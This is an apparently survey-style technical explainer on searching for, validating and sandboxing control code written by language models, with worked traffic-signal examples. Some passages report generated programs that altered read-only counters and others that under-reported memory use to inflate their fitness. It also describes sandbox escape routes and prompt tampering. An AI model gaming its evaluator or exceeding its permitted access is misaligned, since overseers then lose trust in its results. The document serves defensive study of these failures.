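# Sandboxing and validating control code written by language models

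## How language models write control programs

A control program is code that turns measurements of a system into a decision about it. At an intersection, it uses vehicle counts to decide which traffic gets a green light. In a data centre, it picks a server for each arriving job, and in a house with solar panels, it sets how fast the battery charges. Engineers have written such programs by hand for decades. Since about 2022, researchers have also had large language models write them, usually as a function of a few dozen lines. Some traffic researchers call such a program a "skill", roboticists tend to call it a "policy", and people who work on computer systems call it a "heuristic".

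### Deciding at run time, or writing the program beforehand

A language model can control a traffic light directly. Software sends the model a written description of the queues and sets the signal its reply specifies. LLMLight did this with GPT-4 in 2023, and Traffic-R1 does it with a much smaller model trained on traffic. Alternatively, the model can be used only during design. It writes a program, engineers test it, and the finished code runs the light without the model.

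One reason for writing the program beforehand is speed. Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026), whose system *SignalClaw* writes programs for traffic signals, put a single model call at one to three seconds, while the finished code runs in microseconds. This difference matters less for traffic signals than for a processor's cache, which has to discard stored items far more often. In the experiments of *EvoSignal* (2026), a later system of the same kind, controllers choose only once every 30 seconds, which leaves ample time for a three-second call. For traffic, the remaining reason is the expense of running a model for every intersection around the clock, and compact models reduce that too.

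Variation in the model's output matters more. A language model normally samples its output, so it can make different choices for the same queues, and Lei and colleagues argue that this makes such a controller hard to certify. Sommer, Bazan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Self-Improvement for Smarter Energy Systems using Agentic Policy Search*, rejected direct control of a home battery for the same reason, calling the model's actions unpredictable and not reproducible. Engineers can set a model to always pick its most likely output, which removes much of the variation but leaves the decision rule hidden in the model's parameters.

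People can read fixed code, by contrast. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a 59-line Python program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Anyone who reads it can see that above a height of 0.6, the program fires the main engine once the craft falls faster than 1.0 (both in the simulator's units), and can change either number. The neural network used for comparison had about 10,000 parameters and no line that states such a rule.

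Reading a model's explanation of its program is no substitute for reading the code. Lei and colleagues' system pairs each program with a plain-English description of its strategy, but it scores only the code and uses only the code to run the signal.

The drawback of fixed code is that its rules stay the same when conditions change. It responds to traffic, but only in the ways its author foresaw. Sommer and colleagues therefore allow for the model to rewrite the program at intervals, say once a week, using results from operation, while the current version keeps running. Each rewrite is a new program, so the tests the old one passed do not validate it.

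### The search loop at one intersection

Builders usually run a search rather than use the first program a model writes. In each round, the model proposes programs, a simulator scores them, and the best ones go into the next prompt.

An intersection might have four phases, or groups of traffic movements that can safely have green at the same time: through traffic east–west, through traffic north–south, left turns from the east and west, and left turns from the north and south. The generated program only has to give each phase a number. In the design of Lei and colleagues, it checks each pair of entry and exit lanes that the phase serves. For the entry lane, it reads the number of vehicles, the number standing still and the average distance between vehicles; for the exit lane, it reads the number of vehicles and their average spacing. It returns a value for each lane. Code that the model did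 not write adds up these values and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

The search starts from a seed program that only counts waiting vehicles. If nine vehicles wait in the north–south through lanes and four in the east–west ones, north–south gets green.

1. The model proposes candidates, that is, control programs that the search has not yet selected. Its prompt holds the best program so far, the average delay, queue length and throughput which that program achieved, and an instruction about what to improve. Lei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write eight candidates in each round.
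2. Software checks each candidate. It parses the code into a syntax tree, the structured form of a program, and compares the tree with a whitelist, a list of the only variables, operations and functions the code may use. It then runs the code once on dummy inputs. When a candidate fails, the model receives the error message and gets up to three more attempts.
3. A simulator runs the candidates that pass. Here it is SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, which plays an hour of traffic on a grid of 16 intersections.
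4. The simulator's measurements become the fitness, the score by which the search ranks candidates.
5. The search selects. It carries the best program forward unchanged, and a newcomer replaces it only with a higher fitness.
6. Software writes the next prompt. If the average queue was longer than in three quarters of the earlier record, the prompt asks for stronger handling of queues. After three rounds without progress it asks for a different structure altogether. The loop then returns to the first step.

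Lei and colleagues ran 30 rounds, or roughly 240 candidates, and the best program for routine traffic turned up in round 12. Their fitness for routine traffic is

fitness = C − (0.4 × average delay + 0.4 × average queue length) + 0.2 × average throughput

where C is a constant that keeps the numbers positive and cancels out whenever the search compares two programs. The averages run over all intersections and the whole hour, so a candidate gets credit for the later effects of its choices although it looks only at the present moment when it makes them. The weights are the designers' decision. *EvoSignal* reports separate searches with different weights on travel time, queues and waiting, which led to different programs, and nothing in the loop can tell a city which of them it wants.

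Other systems use the same loop with different inputs. A single score gives the model little information about where a program went wrong, so *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also shows images of the program's behaviour to a model that can interpret them. *EvoSignal* adds statistics that compare the demand queued for each phase with how often that phase got a green light. It also starts from 11 seed programs instead of one, each built around a control principle such as pressure, the difference between the queues upstream and downstream of the light.

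In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues address a different weakness. Language models write plausible structure but guess exact values badly, so a good rule with a bad threshold scores poorly and is discarded. Their software replaces every number in a candidate with an adjustable parameter, then tunes the parameters in the simulator by ordinary numerical optimisation before scoring the candidate.

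The loop scores and selects candidates on a set of simulated conditions called search scenarios. Because it keeps whatever does best on them, a high score partly reflects fit to those particular conditions. A held-out scenario is one that played no part in selection. *EvoSignal* ran its main search on one hour of demand (6,295 vehicles) in a 12-intersection network in Jinan, China. It then tested the chosen program unchanged on two other Jinan demand profiles and two from a 16-intersection network in Hangzhou. Lei and colleagues searched on three scenarios and held out three more, which they made by shifting the demand in the first three by 15 per cent. A different city's road network is a harder test than shifted demand.

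Hidden test conditions are held out only if they play no part in selecting programs. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), where the model works as an agent that designs its own experiments between proposals, the evaluator hides its 100 test cases and returns only a fitness score. This stops the agent from copying the test, but if the score decides which program survives, the hidden cases count as search scenarios.

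### From Code as Policies to the systems of 2026

In *Code as Policies* (2022), robotics researchers at Google used a language model to turn a written instruction into a short Python program that called a robot's existing routines for vision and movement. Physical robots ran the programs as the model wrote them, with no search over alternatives. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider use of generated programs as policies for robots and other agents, in physical and simulated worlds.

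The loop comes from FunSearch, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind. FunSearch combined a language model with evolutionary search and found new constructions for the cap set problem in pure mathematics. It was also applied to online bin packing, a task closer to control, in which items arrive one at a time and each must be placed permanently in a bin. The generated program scores every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the one with the highest score. The traffic program described above works the same way, with phases in place of bins, which probably helps explain why the method moved so easily into engineering.

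Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the search from single functions to entire codebases and applied it to the company's own data centres. Programmers outside Google then wrote an open-source counterpart, OpenEvolve, which *EvoSignal* builds on. The traffic work followed within months, starting with *EvolveSignal* (September 2025), which searched for programs that compute a fixed timing plan for a single intersection. The two 2026 systems, from April and October, choose phases from current vehicle counts across a network. By July 2026 the method was also a commercial product. Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that any Google Cloud customer can supply a baseline algorithm and a goal and have AlphaEvolve search for something better.

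### Where the programs have run

Nearly all of this work has taken place in simulators, including all three traffic systems. In home energy, Sommer and colleagues controlled one battery in one simulated house for seven days, with sunshine, demand and prices generated from formulas plus random noise. In robotics, *Code as Policies* ran on physical robots, but the programs that Bosio and colleagues found by search controlled a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Guo and colleagues' lander and Hu and colleagues' racing car are standard simulated test problems.

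Work on computer systems has come closer to real use. *CACHEFORGE* (2026) evolves C++ code that decides what a processor's cache discards, and scores it in a simulator driven by traces of program activity. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) also used recorded traces, to test web-caching rules. They generated rules for congestion control as well, which governs how fast a computer sends data into a network, and fitted those rules into the Linux kernel. This shows that the code can run inside a real operating system, but not how well it performs in long-term use.

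Most of the evidence from real operation comes from one company, Google. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, reviewed systems that schedule and place AI workloads. They found that most of the evidence comes from simulation, that some systems were tried on a real cluster, and that only AlphaEvolve was reported to be used in production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports cache replacement policies and storage rules for the company's Spanner database. A bad choice in these settings mostly wastes computing capacity. Nobody has yet reported comparable use at a traffic intersection, where a bad choice can delay an ambulance.

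### Three ways to fail

A generated program can harm the computer that runs it, crash or hang, or run without errors but make bad decisions. Each of these failures needs its own safeguards, and a program can pass every check for one and still be vulnerable to another.

In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 free access to the code of a cache simulator and asked it ten times for a better rule for discarding items. They found a hidden crash bug, and four of the ten programs altered internal counters that they were only allowed to read. Altering the counters is a mild form of harm to the host; worse forms would be deleting files or copying passwords. A sandbox protects the host by confining generated code. Its whitelist rejects forbidden operations before the code runs, and its isolation separates the running code from the host's files,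 network, credentials and other processes in case the whitelist has a gap.

One of the ten programs freed the same piece of memory twice, an error that can crash a process. Testing missed it because no test triggered it. At an intersection, the equivalent would be a program that stops or loops forever and leaves the light without its next decision. Execution safety means freedom from crashes, memory errors and endless loops. To support it, *CodeEvolve* (2025) runs every candidate under strict time and memory limits. Guo and colleagues give the lowest possible fitness to a program that raises an error, so that the search drops it. Neither measure would reliably catch a fault that is not triggered during the search. Dwivedula and colleagues therefore have the model write in a restricted language without pointers or unbounded loops, in which such faults cannot occur. Once a program is in service,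 engineers can also add a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted program that takes over if the generated one fails.

The third failure can happen without a bug. Suppose the seed program that counts waiting vehicles is running while one car waits to turn left, no other car joins it, and the north–south through lanes always hold at least two vehicles. The left-turn phase scores 1 and never wins, so the driver never gets a green light. The code is legal, accesses nothing it shouldn't, and finishes in microseconds. The problem also barely affects fitness, because among 6,295 vehicles, one driver stuck for a full hour adds less than 0.6 seconds to the average delay per vehicle.

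A sandbox does not help that driver. Developers can help by testing the program on held-out scenarios, searching for inputs on which it fails, or proving that every waiting phase eventually gets its turn. They can also help by adding a runtime limit, which is a rule outside the generated program that bounds or overrides its output during operation, such as a maximum wait.

A program that breaks its host's rules during the search can also corrupt the measurement used to judge its decisions. In a separate search by Dwivedula and colleagues, several candidates reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored object but used up to 40. The cache simulator used the reported figure and admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the hit rate. The candidate with the best score was one of them.

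## Choosing the variables and operations the code may use

The whitelist sets which variables and operations a generated program can use, and it is fixed before the search begins. It limits both what a program can misuse and what the search can find. For example, if no variable holds the time a driver has waited, no candidate can favour the driver who has waited longest, however many rounds the search runs.

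### What a traffic program may read and do

Lei and colleagues set out such a list for their traffic signals. Their framework runs two short pieces of Python for every pair of entry and exit lanes that a phase serves, one piece per lane. The code can use these names:

| Applies to | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entry lane | `num_vehicle` | vehicles on the lane |
| Entry lane | `num_waiting_vehicle` | vehicles slower than 0.1 metres per second |
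| Entry lane | `vehicle_dist` | average distance between vehicles |
| Exit lane | `num_vehicle` | vehicles on the lane |
| Exit lane | `vehicle_dist` | average distance between vehicles |
| Phase | `value[0]` | accumulator for the phase's points |
| Phase | `index` | number of the phase |
| Event programs only | `emergency_distance` | metres to the nearest emergency vehicle |
| Event programs only | `emergency_phase` | phase that this vehicle needs |
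| Event programs only | `bus_count` | approaching buses |
| Event programs only | `bus_delay` | total delay of these buses in seconds |
| Event programs only | `incident_blocked` | number of blocked lanes |
| Event programs only | `congestion_level` | severity from 0 to 3 |

The first five variables are traffic measurements. The phase index lets a program treat one phase differently from another. This is risky if the program is moved to a new site, because phase 2 may be a left turn at one intersection and through traffic at another. The last six are only for separate programs that take over during events such as a breakdown or an approaching ambulance.

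The code may combine these variables with arithmetic, comparisons and if–else branches, and it may call a few of Python's built-in functions. The paper is unclear about which ones. The main text allows `min`, `max` and `abs` (the absolute value), while the appendix's description of the prompt adds `sum`, `len` and `range`. The shorter list is safer for anyone rebuilding the check. `range` produces a run of whole numbers, so the longer list would allow `sum(range(10**12))`, which would keep a processor busy for hours. The shorter list can still allow very long computations, because the published programs also use powers, and `9**9**9` has more than 369 million digits. Only a time limit on the running process will stop an expression like that.

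If the prompt listed six functions but the checker accepted only three, the model would waste attempts on code that the prompt allowed. Builders can avoid this by generating the prompt and the checker from the same file.

The code may not use imports, function definitions, lambda expressions (one-line functions without a name) or attribute access (the dot in an expression like `lane.speed`). Imports would bring in Python's modules for files and networks. Function definitions and lambdas would allow functions that call themselves without end. Attribute access often lets code get out of a sandbox without importing anything. Every value in Python, even a plain number, has attributes that lead to its type, and from there to the other types that the running process has loaded, some of which can open files or start new processes.

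### Parsing, the walk over the tree and the trial run

A candidate has to pass three checks before it reaches the simulator. In the first, Python's parser turns the text into a syntax tree or reports a syntax error. Take the line

`value[0] += 2 * num_waiting_vehicle`

The top node of its tree is "add to", which has two branches. One holds the target, `value[0]`, and the other holds a multiplication, which branches into the constant 2 and the variable.

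The second check visits every node of the tree and looks up its type in the whitelist, along with any variable or function name it contains. The line above passes. The line `import os` fails because import nodes are not on the list. `open("plan.txt")` fails because `open` is not a permitted function, although function calls are a permitted type of node. `value.__class__` fails because attribute access is not on the list. Nobody had to foresee any of these lines, and a feature added to Python next year would fail in the same way.

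Searching the text for forbidden words would be weaker, because it would reject a harmless variable called `important_lane`, which contains "import", and miss a forbidden name that the code assembles from two halves while it runs.

In the third check, the software runs the code on dummy inputs in a separate namespace and confirms that the result is a number. A candidate that fails any of the three checks goes back to the model for another attempt.

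A trial run tests only the branch that its inputs reach. Suppose a program awards `(vehicle_dist - 3) ** 0.5` points, a square root, to lanes with more than five stopped vehicles. Dummy inputs with four stopped vehicles never reach that line. Inputs with eight stopped vehicles and a spacing of 7 produce a valid score of 2. If the spacing is 2 instead, the result is a complex number, which Python cannot rank against the scores of the other phases. Lei and colleagues do not publish their dummy inputs. Simulation will later exercise more branches, but only those that the simulated traffic triggers.

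### Listing what is forbidden instead

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a list of forbidden code for its robots. Before running a program, the software checks it for import statements, names beginning with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`, two functions that run a piece of text as code. If it finds none, it runs the program with Python's `exec` and supplies two dictionaries. One contains the functions the program may need, such as those that locate an object or move the gripper. The other starts empty and stores the variables and functions that the program defines.

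A list of forbidden items allows anything its writers forgot to include. This one omits Python's `open` function, which reads and writes files. Python also adds all its built-in functions to the first dictionary unless the caller supplies a replacement, and Liang and colleagues don't describe one. Their programs can also use NumPy, a numerical library whose `save` function writes to disk. The programs can therefore call many more functions than anyone chose to make available.

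The check is looser because an instruction such as stacking blocks in an empty bowl requires loops, geometry and commands to the arm, so arithmetic on five numbers would not be enough. Liang and colleagues' software also searches the syntax tree for undefined functions that the code calls, and has the model write them. One of their example programs drives the robot sideways until its camera detects an apple. The check accepts this program, although its loop never ends if there is no apple.

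A traffic program has a much smaller job than the robot's program, so a whitelist restricts it less. Its output is also less dangerous, because the surrounding code only uses the score to select one of the prepared phases. No score can give green to two crossing streams of traffic. The robot's program, by contrast, issues movement commands directly and sets the speeds and distances.

### Scoring a lane by hand

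The whitelist says nothing about whether a legal program makes sense. Lei and colleagues print in full the program that did best on the first of their search scenarios, known as generation 19 after the round that produced it. (The program from round 12 was the best across all three scenarios.) Let *w* be the number of stopped vehicles in the entry lane, *n* the number of all vehicles there, and *d* their average spacing. The program gives the entry lane

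- *w* × (max(1, *d*) − *d* mod 3) + ⌊*n* / 4⌋ points if more than five vehicles have stopped,
- 2 × *w* points if one to five have stopped, and
- no points if none have.

Here *d* mod 3 is the remainder after dividing *d* by 3, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a lane with 12 vehicles, 8 of them stopped, the last term is always 3. The spacing decides the rest:

| Average spacing | Calculation | Score |
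|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 × (7 − 1) + 3 | 51 |
| 8 | 8 × (8 − 2) + 3 | 51 |
| 9 | 8 × (9 − 0) + 3 | 75 |
| 2.5 | 8 × (2.5 − 2.5) + 3 | 3 |

Subtracting the remainder rounds the spacing down to a multiple of 3, so the score rises in steps. Increasing the spacing from 7 to 8 adds nothing, while increasing it from 8.9 to 9 adds 24 points. The steps of 3 have no apparent basis in traffic and aren't in the model's written guidance.

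The bottom row is more worrying because, according to its description, this program gives priority to heavy queues. For any spacing from 1 up to 3, the bracket is zero and the stopped vehicles drop out of the score. The lane scores 3 with eight stopped cars, but would have scored 10 with five. In a tightly packed lane of 12 vehicles, the score falls from 10 to 3 when the sixth one stops. The lane would then need 44 vehicles to beat its earlier score.

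Whether any of this happens depends on how the software measures spacing, which the paper defines only as the mean distance between vehicles. The default car in SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* is 5 metres long and stands 2.5 metres behind the car ahead. A standing queue therefore has a spacing of 2.5 if the software measures from bumper to bumper, and 7.5 if it measures from front to front. The eight cars score 3 in the first case and 51 in the second. Vehicles still moving would raise the average spacing somewhat in both cases. The low average delays that Lei and colleagues report do not show which measurement the software uses, since a lane with six stopped cars may be rare in their traffic.

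Whichever definition is used, the program can favor a phase with no waiting vehicles because of how it scores the exit lane. It gives that lane min(10, *m*) × max(0, *e* − 3) points, where *m* is the number of vehicles on it and *e* is their spacing. Suppose nobody is waiting for a certain phase, but five cars with a spacing of 20 are driving away on its exit lane. That phase gets 5 × 17 = 85 points. If the exit lane for the eight stopped cars is empty, their phase gets 51 or 75 points and they stay at red. The model's guidance for this program includes a rule to ignore phases with no waiting vehicles, but the code does not follow it.

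The version printed in the paper's main text omits the remainder and gives eight stopped cars at a spacing of 2.5 a reasonable 20 points. Lei and colleagues also compared 50 of the model's descriptions with the code. They judged 43 to be accurate and found that the other seven left out minor details, such as a term that adjusts for distance. In generation 19, a term of that sort changes the score from 20 points to 3.

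The program passes all three checks because it uses only permitted variables, applies only permitted operators and `max`, and returns a number. A whitelist limits what the code can access but has no bearing on how well the code evaluates traffic conditions.

*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a whitelist of measurements with automated checks on how the code behaves. A language model writes scoring functions that imitate neural networks trained to control traffic lights. Software runs each function on recorded traffic and on extreme inputs, such as all measurements at zero or all at the highest recorded value, and rejects it if the result is not a finite number. The software then takes recorded traffic states and multiplies one measure of demand at a time by 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. It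 returns a function to the model for repair if the score falls as demand rises, if a phase scores higher when its traffic disappears, or if a phase scores lower merely because it is already green.

Generation 19 could fail such a test, depending on how the software defines spacing. Multiplying five stopped vehicles by 1.2 gives six. At a spacing of 2.5, the score drops from 10 to 3 and the program fails, while at 7.5 it rises from 10 to 39 and the program passes. The test would therefore also have shown which definition the software uses.

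Xie and colleagues' software tests a function only at selected points, and they warn that a function that passes may still behave badly in other states or on other road networks. The software also reviews the function before the last step, which adds a constant to each phase's score, tuned separately for every intersection. At one intersection in Hangzhou, these constants range from +0.42 to −0.34. A constant cannot make the score fall as demand rises, but it can cause one phase to be chosen far less often, and the review happens too early to detect that.

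### Misleading names and missing variables

The published program calls the number of stopped vehicles `inlane_2_num_waiting_vehicle`. The sandbox treats this name as an alias for `num_waiting_vehicle` and supplies the count for whichever lane it is scoring, not specifically for lane 2. Lei and colleagues explain the prefix as a leftover from the way the prompt formats its list of variables. The same names appear in *TinyLight* (2022), a traffic controller designed for very cheap chips. There, `inlane_2_num_vehicle` is a mapping from each incoming lane to its number of vehicles, so the "2" means "to".

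The computer handles this correctly, but a person who reviews or edits the code may misread it. An engineer could conclude that the program ignores every lane except the second, or try to add a rule for lane 3 by changing the number. The published table of aliases contains only names with a 2. If the sandbox accepted other numbers too, a program that compared lane 1 with lane 3 would compare a lane with itself and raise no error. Even the official name `num_vehicle` needs care, because it means the entry lane in one piece of code and the exit lane in the other. Rejecting the aliases would add at most a few retries, and giving each measurement only one name would have no downside.

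A missing variable is harder to notice because no line of code looks wrong. The list used by Lei and colleagues omits waiting time and which phase is currently green, and the code cannot store anything between decisions. A driver stuck at a left turn counts as one stopped vehicle whether the wait has been five minutes or fifty. As long as the counts and distances stay the same, any program written from this list will make the same choice again. The whitelist used by Xie and colleagues includes both waiting time and the current phase.

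A program that reads only the five traffic measurements cannot distinguish an ambulance from any other vehicle. In a simulation with an ambulance every five minutes, Lei and colleagues compared their full system, which has the emergency variables, with controllers that lack them. Ambulances were delayed by an average of 14.7 seconds under the full system, 42.3 seconds under MaxPressure, a fixed rule that compares the queues before and after the light, and 55.2 seconds under PI-Light, an earlier method that searches for short scoring formulas. PI-Light had a lower average delay for traffic as a whole than the full system, 9.8 seconds against 11.5, so judging the two by that average alone would favor the one that delays ambulances more. The emergency variables do not account for the entire difference in ambulance delay, because the full system also has a separate emergency program and a rule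 that gives that program priority.

A variable can also be present but lack the detail that matters. The list includes the phase an ambulance needs, but for buses it gives only their number and total delay across the whole intersection. These figures are the same for every phase, so adding them to each score does not change the ranking. The bus program that the search selected uses neither figure. It scores stopped vehicles and density, much like a routine program. Lei and colleagues credit it with extending green for the phases that serve buses, and they report a delay of 9.8 seconds per person, compared with 38.7 under MaxPressure. But the code as printed cannot identify which phase a bus needs, so the gain must come from something else.

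Similarly, the program for breakdowns can read how many lanes are blocked but not which ones. While any lane is blocked, it works around this by giving each entry lane five points per moving vehicle and none for stopped vehicles. This keeps green time away from the blocked lane, but an unblocked lane with 12 cars stopped at a red light also scores zero, while a lane with a single car moving towards the intersection scores five. The program still had the lowest average delay of the five controllers in the breakdown scenario. That scenario blocks one lane for only five minutes of a simulated hour, so a few queues wrongly scored zero would hardly affect the average.

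Every variable on the list must also be available at the real intersection. A simulator can report the exact spacing of all vehicles and the class of each one. Lei and colleagues note that their event detection assumes perfect signals, and that real detection of emergency vehicles by satellite positioning can lag by 5 to 15 seconds. An ambulance travelling at 20 metres per second, the speed in their scenario, covers 100 to 300 metres in that time. Their detector reports ambulances only within 200 metres of the intersection, so some would pass through it before the program received the variable.

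### How tight the list should be

Each restriction removes some bad programs from the search and possibly some good ones. Dwivedula and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating rules for what a cache, a store of data kept close at hand, should discard when it is full. They measured how much each rule reduced cache misses compared with first-in, first-out (FIFO), which discards whatever has been there longest.

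| What the model could write | Faults | Improvement on FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule, in a search loop of 50 rounds | under-reported memory use | 1.2–13.66% after correction |
| Any code in the simulator, as an agent, in ten runs | four programs altered read-only counters; one memory bug | 0.2–23% |
| A choice among eight objects preselected by a fixed rule | no safety faults | 0.05–7.76% or 0.01–0.19%, depending on the fixed rule |

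The ranges are for the best program of each kind across ten recorded workloads. Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the understated memory use by hand before measuring the gain in the first row. With free editing, a high score did not mean the code was clean. The agent's best program was one of those that overwrote read-only data, and its second-best contained the memory bug. That bug was in the routine that deletes a particular object on request, and the tests never included such a request.

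The sizes of these gains are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 3 to 5.1 per cent for the search loop, before correction, and 36.4 to 46.8 per cent for the agent. The agent beats the narrow design on either set of figures, but it is unclear from the appendix whether the search loop does.

In the narrow design, a fixed rule picked eight objects and the generated function only decided which of them to discard. No safety fault turned up, but there was almost nothing to gain. When the fixed rule was "least recently used", the best function reached 0.05 to 7.76 per cent, compared with 0.04 to 7.53 for the rule alone. When it was FIFO, the best function improved on it by 0.19 per cent at most. The gains were small because the fixed rule had already spared every object but eight, not because the function lacked information. It could use the size and age of each object, how often and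 how recently programs had used it, and how these figures compared with the rest of the cache.

This led Dwivedula and colleagues to an intermediate design, Vulcan, in which the model writes only the function that makes the decision and other code does the rest. The function takes one of two forms. A ranking function returns a score for one object at a time, and trusted code sorts the objects and discards the lowest-scoring ones. A value function returns a single number, for example how many servers to run. Both are stateless, meaning they keep nothing between calls. The model writes both in Vulcan's restricted language, Anvil.

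Useful rules often depend on history, which a stateless function cannot store. Vulcan keeps this history in "listeners", prewritten components that the model can attach to a raw measurement. One listener keeps a moving average, another keeps the last *N* values, and a third tracks the position of an object relative to all the others. The model chooses the listener and its settings, and the listener's own code, which engineers have reviewed once, stores and updates the data.

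The clearest result is in cloud scheduling. Providers sell spare machines cheaply but can take them back at any moment, so a program must choose whether a job with a deadline should use a spare machine, use a full-price one or wait. Dwivedula and colleagues measured savings relative to a simple greedy rule in 21,600 simulated cases, 95 per cent of which were not used in the search. Their program saved 4.9 times as much as the best handwritten rule, and 1.7 times as much as a program found by a search that allowed free editing and ran for the same number of rounds. Removing the listeners cut the savings to about 38 per cent of the full version's, because the program could no longer detect whether spare machines had recently been scarce. In a harder task that also involved choosing among regions, Vulcan saved about 7 per cent less than free editing.

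For caching, they ran separate searches on 32 combinations of workload, cache size and object size, and compared the results with nine established rules. The generated program beat all nine in two cases and ranked in the top three in 13. In the most striking case, it missed 35.4 per cent of requests, while two recent hand-written rules missed 73.4 and 72.5 per cent. Listeners made little difference here. The generated rules took on average 13.4 times as long to run as FIFO. In a third task, deciding which data to move into a computer's fastest memory, one program outperformed a strong existing system by 14 per cent on the workload used in its search and matched it on three others. Another program did 4 per cent worse than that system on the workload used in its own search.

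These cache results come from different workloads than the ten in the table, so the three designs can't all be compared on equal terms. The direct evidence that a restricted design can keep up with free editing comes from the two scheduling tasks, where the restricted design clearly won one and narrowly lost the other. This evidence suggests that engineers can strictly limit what the code may change while still giving it plenty to read and choose from. The work is modest. For each task, the developers exposed between 3 and 11 raw measurements and wrote 62 to 104 lines of code around the generated function.

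The traffic program of Lei and colleagues already resembles a ranking function, with phases in place of cached objects, but it has no listeners. Engineers could make the driver at the left turn visible to the program without letting the generated code store anything. A trusted timer could record when each phase last had green and supply the elapsed seconds as one more variable on the list. The search might still not find a program that uses this variable, since the bus program it produced doesn't use either of its bus variables.

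## Isolating the code while it is tested and while it runs

The simplest way to run a candidate is to check it and execute it in the same Python process as the simulator. The candidate then shares the simulator's memory and permissions. If the whitelist has a gap, code that gets through can read and change whatever the simulator can, including the fitness it is about to receive, the user's files and any password stored in the process's environment. The operating system does not block this, because the process is allowed to do all of it. Programmers have repeatedly found ways around sandboxes that exist only inside a programming language.

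Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, are frank about this. Their software runs programs that language models write to analyse electricity grids. It redirects output files into a working directory, replaces calls that would open a browser, and stops a program after 60 seconds. They say these safeguards do not form a security boundary, because most of the programs run with the same rights as the software supervising them. Nothing in it blocks network connections or caps memory. They list four threat surfaces:

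- The generated program is arbitrary Python and has all the privileges of the environment it runs in.
- It can leave side effects in the file system and the process environment.
- An operator may accept a result that describes the wrong grid or operating point, or apply a correct result outside the conditions it was validated for.
- The software copies documentation into the model's prompt, so an outdated or tampered document can steer what the model writes.

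Isolation addresses only the first two. The third is common. In a sample of answers that matched the correct number, roughly one in five came from a program that had not done the requested analysis. To guard against the fourth, Wu and colleagues recommend logging the source, version and hash of every text that enters the prompt. In a search loop, those texts include earlier candidates and their error messages.

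### Five layers and what each one separates

**A restricted interpreter** adds controls to the language itself. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the bank Capital One. The interpreter checks the code's syntax tree against a whitelist, then executes the tree one node at a time, so it can count loop iterations and track the depth of function calls. Calls to outside tools go through a separate proxy with its own time limits. If STELP blocks a program, a language model turns the error into advice, and the model that wrote the program tries again.

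Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 harmful ones, which they made by having a model insert known types of fault into the harmless ones. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1 per cent of the harmless programs. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for suspicious patterns, blocked 68 per cent of the harmful programs and allowed 93 per cent of the harmless ones. STELP's list of permitted functions stopped 311 of the harmful programs, while 19 ran into the time limit.

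The perfect score is limited evidence, because the harmful programs contain standard faults such as endless loops and forbidden file reads, and nobody who had studied STELP tried to get past it. Shinde and colleagues also wrote the permissions by hand to fit the harmless programs in the same test set, so the 98.1 per cent was not measured on held-out programs. The permissions allow attribute access, function definitions and imports from eight modules, all of which the traffic whitelist of Lei and colleagues forbids. STELP's designers recommend it as one layer among several.

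**A separate process** has its own memory, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. A program must also go through the kernel to open a file, start another process or use the network. A filter can refuse these requests, which are known as system calls. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, built a Linux sandbox from such filters, and it gave the expected result in all ten of their checks on files, network, processes and memory. Separate processes also contain crashes. Wu and colleagues run some of their tests this way, so a crash in a grid simulator's compiled code ends only that test.

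**A container** gives the code its own view of the files, processes and network. It still uses the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let the code escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. Running the container on gVisor exposes less of the host's kernel, because gVisor handles most system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

**WebAssembly** is a compact instruction format that browser makers introduced in 2017. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (Seidler, Krause and Ulbrich, 2025) explains how it confines code. A program can address only its own block of memory, and the runtime that executes it rejects any address beyond the end of that block. To reach a file, a sensor or the network, the program must call a function that the host has chosen to supply. The program can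 run inside the host's process, so the protection depends on a correct runtime, and Seidler and colleagues note that verifying the faster runtimes, which compile the code, remains an open problem. Python is a poor fit because the module must include the whole interpreter, but a short scoring function would be easy to translate into C or Rust first.

**A small virtual machine** has its own kernel. Code that breaks out of that kernel must still get past the software that runs the virtual machine. Wang and Zheng recommend this layer over their own for running hostile code from several customers on one computer.

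The times below come from Shinde and colleagues, Wang and Zheng, and two other studies. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports how long sandboxes take to start. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (Esper, Freitas and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for a mobile-phone base station's control loop, which took 106 microseconds without isolation. The studies used different machines and programs, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

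| Layer | Start-up | Added time while running | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter (STELP) | not reported | median 0.19 ms per script, worst case 520 ms | Shinde and colleagues |
| Process with system-call filters (Sandlock) | about 6 ms | too small to measure on a database server | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (Docker) | about 300 ms | 8 microseconds per loop | Wang and Zheng; Esper and colleagues |
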